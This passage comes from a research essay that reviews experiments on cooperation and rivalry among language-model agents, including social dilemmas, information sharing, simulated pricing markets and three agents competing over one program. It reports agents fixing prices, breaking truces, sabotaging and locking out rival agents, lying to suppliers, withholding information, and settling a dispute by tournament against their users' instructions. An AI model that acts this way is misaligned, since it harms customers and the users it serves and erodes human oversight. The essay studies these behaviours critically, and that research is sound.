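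Liu and colleagues found that the content of the visible history matters more than its length. When they replaced it with an invented history of the same length in which everybody had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered. They also found that cooperation often fell less when the agents answered without reasoning first.

In another test, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, which had shown the decline in all four games, on samples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one of the games. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, depending on the game. The researchers selected the samples by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate.

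### What post-training changes

If post-training makes models agreeable, it should also make them cooperate more. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after learning from text alone, after further training on examples of good answers, and after training on people's preferences or on rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of seven social dilemmas and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty.

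The table gives some of the averages. The first four rows show cooperation rates when agents could see 40 rounds. In the public goods game, players can contribute to a shared fund. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of three players can pay to help the other two.

| | Text alone | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, contributing a unit costs 0.2 | 60% | 43% | 42% |
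| Public goods, contributing a unit costs 0.6 | 57% | 34% | 31% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, help is worth 2.4 times its cost | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, help is worth 1.1 times its cost | 54% | 13% | 9% |
| Change in cooperation when agents see 40 rounds instead of 2 | −1 point | −8 points | −11 points |

On average, post-trained models cooperated less, and their cooperation fell more when they could see a longer history. Most of this extra drop appeared after training on examples, before any training on preferences or rewards. These results do not fit the simple idea that post-training makes models nice to everyone.

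They also don't show that the untuned models were especially cooperative. A player that picked at random would cooperate half the time, and these models cooperated about 54% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the payoffs. Some of their apparent cooperation may therefore have had nothing to do with the game. But they did respond to other games, since they cooperated 85–87% of the time in one that rewards joining a successful group project.

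Post-trained models responded more to incentives. As the cost of contributing to the fund rose from 0.2 to 0.6, their cooperation fell by about 10 points, compared with about 3 points for models trained on text alone. The exchange account predicts a fall, but this one is small given that the cost tripled. In the prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity could have sustained full cooperation at every payoff tested. Even when help was worth only 1.1 times its cost, this required a 91% chance of another round, and the prompt stated a 99% chance. The post-trained models therefore failed to obtain most of the available gain.

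Liu and colleagues also gave the models the same invented histories and told them either that the current round was the last or that another was 99% likely. On the exchange account, cooperation should collapse in a last round. Averaged over all three stages, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 61% in the last round and 64% when another round was likely. In the public goods game, the rates were 74% and 73%. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint from 44% to 59%, and the effect was largest in models trained on preferences or rewards. So the prospect of future rounds affects these small models' choices in some games but has almost no effect in others.

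### Changing what cooperation pays

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for the exchange account. The study took four social dilemmas and added arrangements that, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Six models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, played in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points.

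In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 points (T), mutual cooperators get 2 each (R), mutual defectors get 1 each (P), and a lone cooperator gets 0 (S). One arrangement was a contract requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so neither player has a reason to defect.

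Another arrangement was a mediator that players could ask to move for them. It might cooperate for both players if both ask, and defect for a player who asks alone, which protects that player. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

The remaining arrangements relied on repetition, with an 80% chance of another round. Players either kept the same partner or changed partners and saw a record of the new partner's past moves. One version of this reputation system also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

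The second column of the table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0% means everybody defected and 100% means everybody cooperated. The third column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection for earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None, single meeting | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with the longer record | 23% | not calculated |
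| Reputation | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In a single meeting, all the recent models almost always defected, which they should not have done if they cooperated out of habit. The older GPT-4o was the only exception, cooperating about half the time. The models cooperated much more when the arrangements rewarded cooperation, and their written reasoning most often mentioned their own payoff and the equilibrium of the game. Selection then raised cooperation further, because the models that cooperated well under these arrangements also got higher payoffs.

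Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior depended heavily on the setting. It was one of four Anthropic models that cooperated 69–72% of the time in Affonso's dilemmas, but it almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' study when players met only once. Affonso's games were repeated, which gives players a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues had also told the models to pursue their own points. Incentives can guide an agent only if it has a goal, and these instructions supplied one. The experiment therefore shows that models can cooperate because it earns them points when they have been told to pursue points, but it is weaker evidence of what they do without that instruction.

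In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round at 70%, 80% or 90%, and cooperation under repetition barely changed. This is weaker evidence against the exchange account than it seems, because the chance needed to sustain cooperation is only (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. Selfish reciprocators could therefore have cooperated at all three values. A better test would include chances below one half, where cooperation should stop if the account is right.

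The reputation results are a more serious problem for the view that models cooperate because it pays. With reputation, models cooperated more when another round became less likely, the opposite of what this view predicts. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Reputation produced much less cooperation than repeated dealings with one partner, although in theory either can sustain full cooperation. Something other than incentives must explain the difference. A likely explanation is that models have trouble using complicated records, since they cooperated even less when given the longer record.

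### Bargaining over free information

Reasoning about exchange can also hinder cooperation when agents have no need to trade. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work together for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could request pieces from each other and send them for free without losing them. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

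Agents in this game lose nothing and risk nothing by sharing, so sharing is not cooperation in the strict sense. It should be easier than cooperation, even for selfish agents. Agents that requested everything they needed, answered every request and submitted finished tasks immediately completed about 204 tasks.

OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that number. The less capable o3-mini completed 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79%. General ability did not predict the result across the eight models tested, though that is too few to rule out a connection.

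To find out why o3 did so badly, the researchers automated each half of the exchange separately. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could work out what to ask for and finish its tasks. It reached only 15% when the system made all the requests and left o3 to answer them, because its agents withheld information that others had asked for.

The agents' private notes suggest that most of o3's tasks went unfinished because every copy treated its pieces of information as goods to trade and waited for something in return. In 39% of o3's notes, the agents wrote of withholding information or using it as leverage, and one wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". The instructions did not mention bargaining, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

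This complicates both the inherited-disposition explanation and the exchange account. Human writing is full of markets and negotiations, so a model can learn to haggle from it as easily as to share. The inherited-disposition explanation fits the o3 result if the task resembled a market closely enough to trigger haggling. But because it fits both generosity and haggling, it can't predict either without an account of which situations trigger which habit.

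Yadav and colleagues then compared a change in pay with a change in wording, and found that which helped more depended on the model. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a finished task earned, raised o3's output by 191%, to about 100 tasks. Adding explicit steps to the general instructions (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) raised it by 83%. The explicit steps helped the other models more, raising GPT-5-mini's output by 99%, compared with 75% for the bonus, and DeepSeek-R1's by 78%, compared with 47%.

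### Agreeableness, human text and training as subagents

In a July 2026 test, OpenAI agents running in parallel helped one another, and some gave up their own tasks to do so. The evaluation organisation METR examined the test the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Giving up a task to help another agent is cooperation in the strict sense, and at least three habits from training could produce it.

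One possible explanation is agreeableness. Post-training rewards answers that people like, so a model may learn to do what people ask, and may then do what other agents ask too. In *COOPSHIFT*, however, post-trained models cooperated less than models trained on text alone. The recent models in *CoopEval* defected when instructed to seek their own points, which suggests that they were more agreeable towards the person instructing them than towards their partner. o3 also refused requests even though its instructions favoured granting them. Agreeableness may explain why an agent helps when asked, but it is a poor general explanation of cooperation between agents.

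The idea that models learn to cooperate from human text has better support. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that a model cooperated by default before post-training, and showed that particular words trigger this behavior. But developers train their models on much the same kind of writing, and the models still differ greatly in how much they cooperate. Text can supply the habits, but later training probably determines which ones a model uses. Affonso reaches a similar view, but he can't establish the cause because he did not vary the training.

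The third possibility is training as subagents. A developer can train a model to split a large job among copies of itself, called *subagents*, and reward them for the final result. A subagent then earns more reward by dropping its own part to rescue another's, if the whole job benefits. The OpenAI Five players were in the same situation at full team spirit, when any net gain to the team was worth a personal loss. Copies trained this way might keep helping each other later, when each has a separate task and no shared reward.

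This explanation makes narrower predictions than the other two. The habit should be strongest between agents that appear to be working on the same job, and weaker towards strangers or in a prisoner's dilemma played for points. It should also appear only after the training in question. Yadav and colleagues' game resembles subagent work quite closely, since copies of one model pursued a common total, yet several models shared poorly. At least for those models, running as parallel copies was not enough to make them helpful.

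None of these studies compares a model before and after training as a subagent, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. Researchers with access to both versions could test it by giving each agent its own task and score, then having one agent ask another for help that would delay the helper's task. The prompt would describe the agent asking for help as part of the same job in some runs and as a stranger working for someone else in others. If subagent training explains the cooperation, the model should help teammates much more than strangers after training but only slightly more before it, whereas if agreeableness explains it, the model should help both.

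If subagent training is the cause, then cooperation was rewarded during training, even if it isn't rewarded when the agent helps. Delton and colleagues similarly explain human generosity to strangers as a habit that repeated dealings once made beneficial. An agent can therefore help at its own expense because of past exchange or a past shared reward, and an experiment that varies only current payoffs won't detect this.

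## How language-model agents with opposed goals behave

The o3 agents withheld information from each other even though their instructions gave them a common goal. Many agents will have conflicting goals because they work for rival shops or for people who want different things done with the same computer.

A developer can put a model in competition by telling it in the prompt that it has rivals. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model competes with its existing habits. Training a model on competition does change its parameters, and what it learns from winning and losing may affect its behaviour long after the competition ends.

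The contest account predicts that if rivals make truces because fighting is wasteful, agents placed in competition should make them within a single run. It also predicts that if competition between groups breeds a lasting willingness to cooperate, as Bowles argued about war, models trained in competing groups should show that willingness too. Nearly all the evidence comes from agents placed in competition rather than models trained in it.

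### Agents that fix prices

Simple learning programs could keep prices high before language models could run a shop. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, yet they usually learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

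That is a form of reciprocity, which independent learners rarely learn in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Calvano's programs had many prices to choose from and trained for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Either difference could explain why they did better.

Language models can collude without any such practice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each of which paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

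In this kind of game, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If the wholesale price is 10 and all the other sellers charge 15, a seller who charges 14.99 gets all the customers. The others have the same reason to undercut her, so in a single round the price falls to about 10 and nobody makes a profit.

Repetition changes this. If *n* sellers keep to an agreed price and share a total profit of Π, each gets Π/*n* per round, which is the reward R for cooperating. A seller who undercuts the rest by a penny gets almost all of Π, which is the temptation T. If the others respond with a permanent price war, the punishment P is zero. Axelrod's condition for cooperation then becomes

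*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1 − 1/*n*.

Three selfish sellers can sustain a cartel if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, and eight can if it is at least seven-eighths. The exchange account therefore predicts price-fixing whenever sellers expect to keep competing and can see one another's prices.

If a hundred customers each buy one item at 15 instead of 10, they pay the sellers 500 more in total. Some people will also stop buying at the higher price, and their loss benefits nobody.

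The contest account could also apply here, because each seller would be better off if the others went out of business. By the test applied earlier to truces, a cartel is a truce. The sellers gain by ending a rivalry they created, and reciprocity sustains their agreement without any competition between groups.

After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed everyone's prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they were competing as hard as they could. It is collusion only if the matched price was well above the wholesale price, and Anthropic doesn't give the matched price.

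Anthropic suggests that competition disappears because copies of one model think alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. Thinking alike can also prevent cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to run their own jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

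The exchange account explains the difference between the shops and the shared system fairly well. A seller can see who has cut prices and respond. The agents sharing the system had no other way to coordinate, so an agent that held back would probably just have left more room for the others. The prisoner's dilemma result is harder to explain, because those agents could talk and met repeatedly. If they knew which round was last, the same reasoning could have led them all to defect, but this is a guess.

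### Three agents and one program

In a second experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a separate machine, each in a different programming language. Only one version could end up running, so the copies couldn't share success the way sellers can share a market. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model. They based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real use.

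Every model tested quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes by disguising their programs or locking the others out of the machine. Their mistake is understandable, because an agent that finds its work undone sees the same thing whether the other agent is hostile or following different instructions. Two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating for a long time after a single misreading, and these agents had much more powerful ways to retaliate.

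Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or never settled. When Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled a conflict, they mostly did so within two hours.

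In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

The truces fit the contest account, because the agents were evenly matched and their fighting threatened to make the program unusable for everyone. But the payoffs were the same for every model, including Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5, so they can't explain why one model nearly always made peace and another usually didn't. The difference must come from the models, either from how well they understand other agents' aims or from a disposition they acquired in training.

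Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 suggest that the models' disposition led them to cooperate. In these runs, one agent won by locking the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. An agent that cared only about the prize would have had no reason to do this, because its rivals were no longer a threat. Greater ability did not make the models gentler from the start, though. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

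The 98% figure needs some caution because each model faced only copies of itself, so a model inclined to make peace always met partners with the same inclination. Axelrod and Hamilton's reciprocators did well in clusters for the same reason. A test with two Mythos 5 agents and one Opus 4.6 agent would show whether the peacemakers can protect themselves. The result also comes from a company's post about its own models, and no other developer's models took part.

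### Settling the conflict by tournament

When agents can't divide a prize, they can still agree to give each of them a chance of winning it. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to write the program in each language, compare how well the versions performed and keep the best.

All three agents might accept a draw because fighting would leave them worse off. Three equal rivals in a Tullock contest each end up with a ninth of the prize's value on average, while a fair draw would give each a third. Even an unfair draw can be better than fighting for all three. The two less favoured agents gain by agreeing as long as each has more than a one-in-nine chance of winning, so the favourite could have a chance of almost seven in nine.

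One agent seems to have understood this. It had been told to use Rust, a language known for speed, and noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win a performance test. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that the others would see as neutral, warning itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". An agent with a slower language might have preferred to compare ease of maintenance. Choosing a measure therefore meant bargaining over who would benefit most from peace, and an exchange theorist would expect each side to push for favourable terms.

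The agents using Go and TypeScript lost the test and, more surprisingly, handed the program over to the Rust agent. By the estimate above, a loser could still expect a ninth of the prize if it went back to fighting, and nothing if it kept its word. Anthropic mentions nothing that forced the losers to comply. They behaved like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, who keep agreements even with someone they will meet only once. A habit learned from human writing, in which good losers usually concede, could explain this better than the payoffs do.

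The users who had asked for Go and TypeScript did not get them, and they had not agreed to the tournament. The agents' cooperation resembled the cartel because it went against the interests of the people they worked for. Anthropic sees this as a risk to human oversight. The truces in which agents stopped and asked a human were probably better for users, because they left the choice to someone who could consult all three.

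### Threatening agents with removal

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions over several rounds while reading one another's answers. In the competitive version, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would receive nothing and be "removed from the platform". They left this out of the prompt in the ordinary version.

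Another language model rated each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on other agents and flattery. Higher scores for competitive behaviour mean more of these behaviours. The table gives the results for a group made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Quality is scored from 0 to 1 and means accuracy for the search questions and the factual reliability of claims for the other two tasks.

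| Task | Competitive behaviour, ordinary debate | Competitive behaviour, with threat | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, with threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions with one right answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The agents became much more hostile, especially when no answer was clearly right, and their claims became less reliable. Adding a neutral judge that commented on the answers after each round lowered the competitive score for essays from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised factual reliability from 0.26 to 0.36. But it also lowered accuracy on the search questions from 0.20 to 0.10.

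Neither account predicts cooperation in this contest. Four players can form alliances even in a zero-sum game, but only one could win here, so allies would have had nothing to share. The result counts against the looser idea that pressure to survive brings agents together, but not against theories of group competition, because there were no teams.

The reason the agents behaved so badly is less clear. According to the prompt, an evaluator would choose the winning proposal and completing the task came first, so making unreliable claims was an odd way to try to win. The agents may have been imitating how people argue when a lot is at stake. After the debates, Ma and colleagues told every agent in one interview that it had won and in another that it had lost. When told they had won, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 praised the others about 95% of the time or more, while Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised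 them 60% of the time. This suggests that for three of the four models, the hostility largely ended with the contest. The threat of removal may not have caused the hostility, though, because the prompt introduced the single winner and the words "zero-sum game" at the same time as the threat.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) studied agents that could run out of resources. The agents were five small models, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters each, in a simulation of 30 days. Generating each word used energy, and larger models used more. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, and split the reward if several answered the same one correctly. An agent with no energy left shut down until another agent donated some. The prompt set each agent's goal, which was to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's total in the other.

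With individual goals, no model donated anything, even though the two largest models shut down in all five runs. With the shared goal, one of the smallest models spent 29% of its actions on donations, and the others spent between 0% and 13%. The two largest models received 59 donations over the five runs. The model that donated most shut down in two runs as a result, which had never happened to it with individual goals.

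The absence of donations fits the exchange account. With individual goals, the three small models never ran out of energy, so they would never have needed a large model to return the favour and would not have gained by helping one. The results do not support the contest account, because hardship alone did not make the agents help each other. Even when the researchers increased the hardship by halving the number of jobs, agents with individual goals donated nothing.

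The donations under the shared goal followed from the instructions, as did the teammates' behaviour in Tonini and Galke's tournaments. They may not have served the goal. The largest model earned back only about 36 units of energy for every 100 it spent, so reviving it probably reduced the total that the donors were supposed to maximise. The agents seem to have assumed that cooperating meant rescuing others, without checking whether it helped.

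Open hostility was also rare. In another version, agents could pay 10 units to make a job worthless to whoever took it. Only one model did this, four times in all, and only when it had individual goals. Self-interest was more visible in the agents' advice. Agents with individual goals more often recommended the same job to several others, who would have to split the reward, while planning to do something else themselves. Hansen and colleagues ran each version only five times, and more capable models might find sabotage more useful.

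### Truces in the vending-machine business

The longest-running contest between language models takes place in a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Futurism. The models can email one another, trade and send money.

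The agents have tried to escape these price wars much as the exchange account predicts. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, with prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. But many of the agreements did not last. In a contest in July 2026, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

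Undercutting a cartel by one cent can be tempting. Suppose three sellers buy bottles at $1.50 each and sell 30 a day between them, and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and makes $6.50 a day. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20, a gain of $12.70 on the first day. If the others respond by dropping to $1.50 for good, the cheat gives up $6.50 a day and has lost its gain by the end of the second day of the price war. But if they only match the new price, everyone makes $6.40 a day, and the cheat would need 127 days to lose what it gained. Matching a small price cut is therefore far too mild to deter it, so a cartel needs to threaten something worse.

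The agents' instructions may also have encouraged cheating. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down less profitable agents at the end of the year. When every member of a cartel honours it, they all do equally well, so an agent that wants to finish ahead has to cheat while the others keep their prices up. If Sol had similar instructions, it had good reason to propose a price floor and then break it.

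TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model, Sol, and one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 had recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

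The model that broke the fewest truces therefore earned the least, though three models are too few to show that honesty was the reason. An earlier result suggests that an agent can win without cheating. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article's source is Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, so he was not neutral.

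### What happened when Anthropic removed some business training

The Arena tests finished models, so most of its results are about placement. Opus 4.8 is a partial exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

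Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no instances of the deception or grabs for power that recent Claude models had shown, such as lying about refunds or using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and frequently threatened price wars against agents that broke the agreed price. In one run it considered whether anyone might report it, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also told a competitor that a price war would ruin the competitor first.

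The price-fixing outlasted the training, which is useful evidence for the exchange account. The cartel was profitable whether or not anyone had trained the model to be a tough trader, and the threats were the kind of retaliation that holds a cartel together. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to do so because of possible penalties, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. A disposition can therefore prevent cooperation between rivals as well as support it, and customers would be better off with Sonnet 4.5.

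The change also made Opus 4.8 worse at ordinary trade. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. The table shows how much money each model had at the end of a year running a business with no competing models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
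|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

The missing training probably explains only part of the gap, which is about $7,900 at maximum effort and $2,200 at high effort. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 generated about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects that this made it condense its memory more often and forget more. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the change in honesty came from the training.

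The improvement did not carry over to every later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned in Fable 5, another Claude model, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In an Arena contest against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Without knowing how Fable 5's training differed, we can't tell whether the cause was the same.

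### Training on zero-sum games

The business training resembles training on competition more than any of the other tests do, but the resemblance is weak. A shop and its supplier both gain from a sale, so running a business is not a zero-sum game. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the training rewarded the model for beating other agents or only for making money.

None of the studies described here trains a language model by self-play on zero-sum games and then measures whether it cooperates more or less in other settings. Such training could make a model less cooperative, because a model that has only played against opponents might learn to treat everyone as an opponent. It could also make a model more cooperative by improving its ability to predict how others will respond, which Weis and colleagues' agents needed before they could push one another into cooperation. Piche and colleagues found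 that reinforcement learning made language models greedier, but they trained the models on social dilemmas that rewarded greed.

A direct test would train three copies of one model in different ways. The first would play duels against itself. The second would play in teams that compete with other teams, where each member gives up something of its own to help its team. The third would practise equally difficult tasks alone. All three would then play the same social dilemmas with strangers, with neutral names for the moves and no rival group. The contest account predicts more cooperation from the copy trained in teams, because only that copy learned to make sacrifices for a group with a rival. It predicts no gain for the duelling copy. If the strangers meet only once and have no reputations, the exchange account predicts that all three copies will defect.

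The team-trained copy might cooperate simply because it learned to help teammates, whether or not they had a rival. A fourth copy should therefore train in teams with the same personal sacrifices and rewards for success, but no other team to beat.
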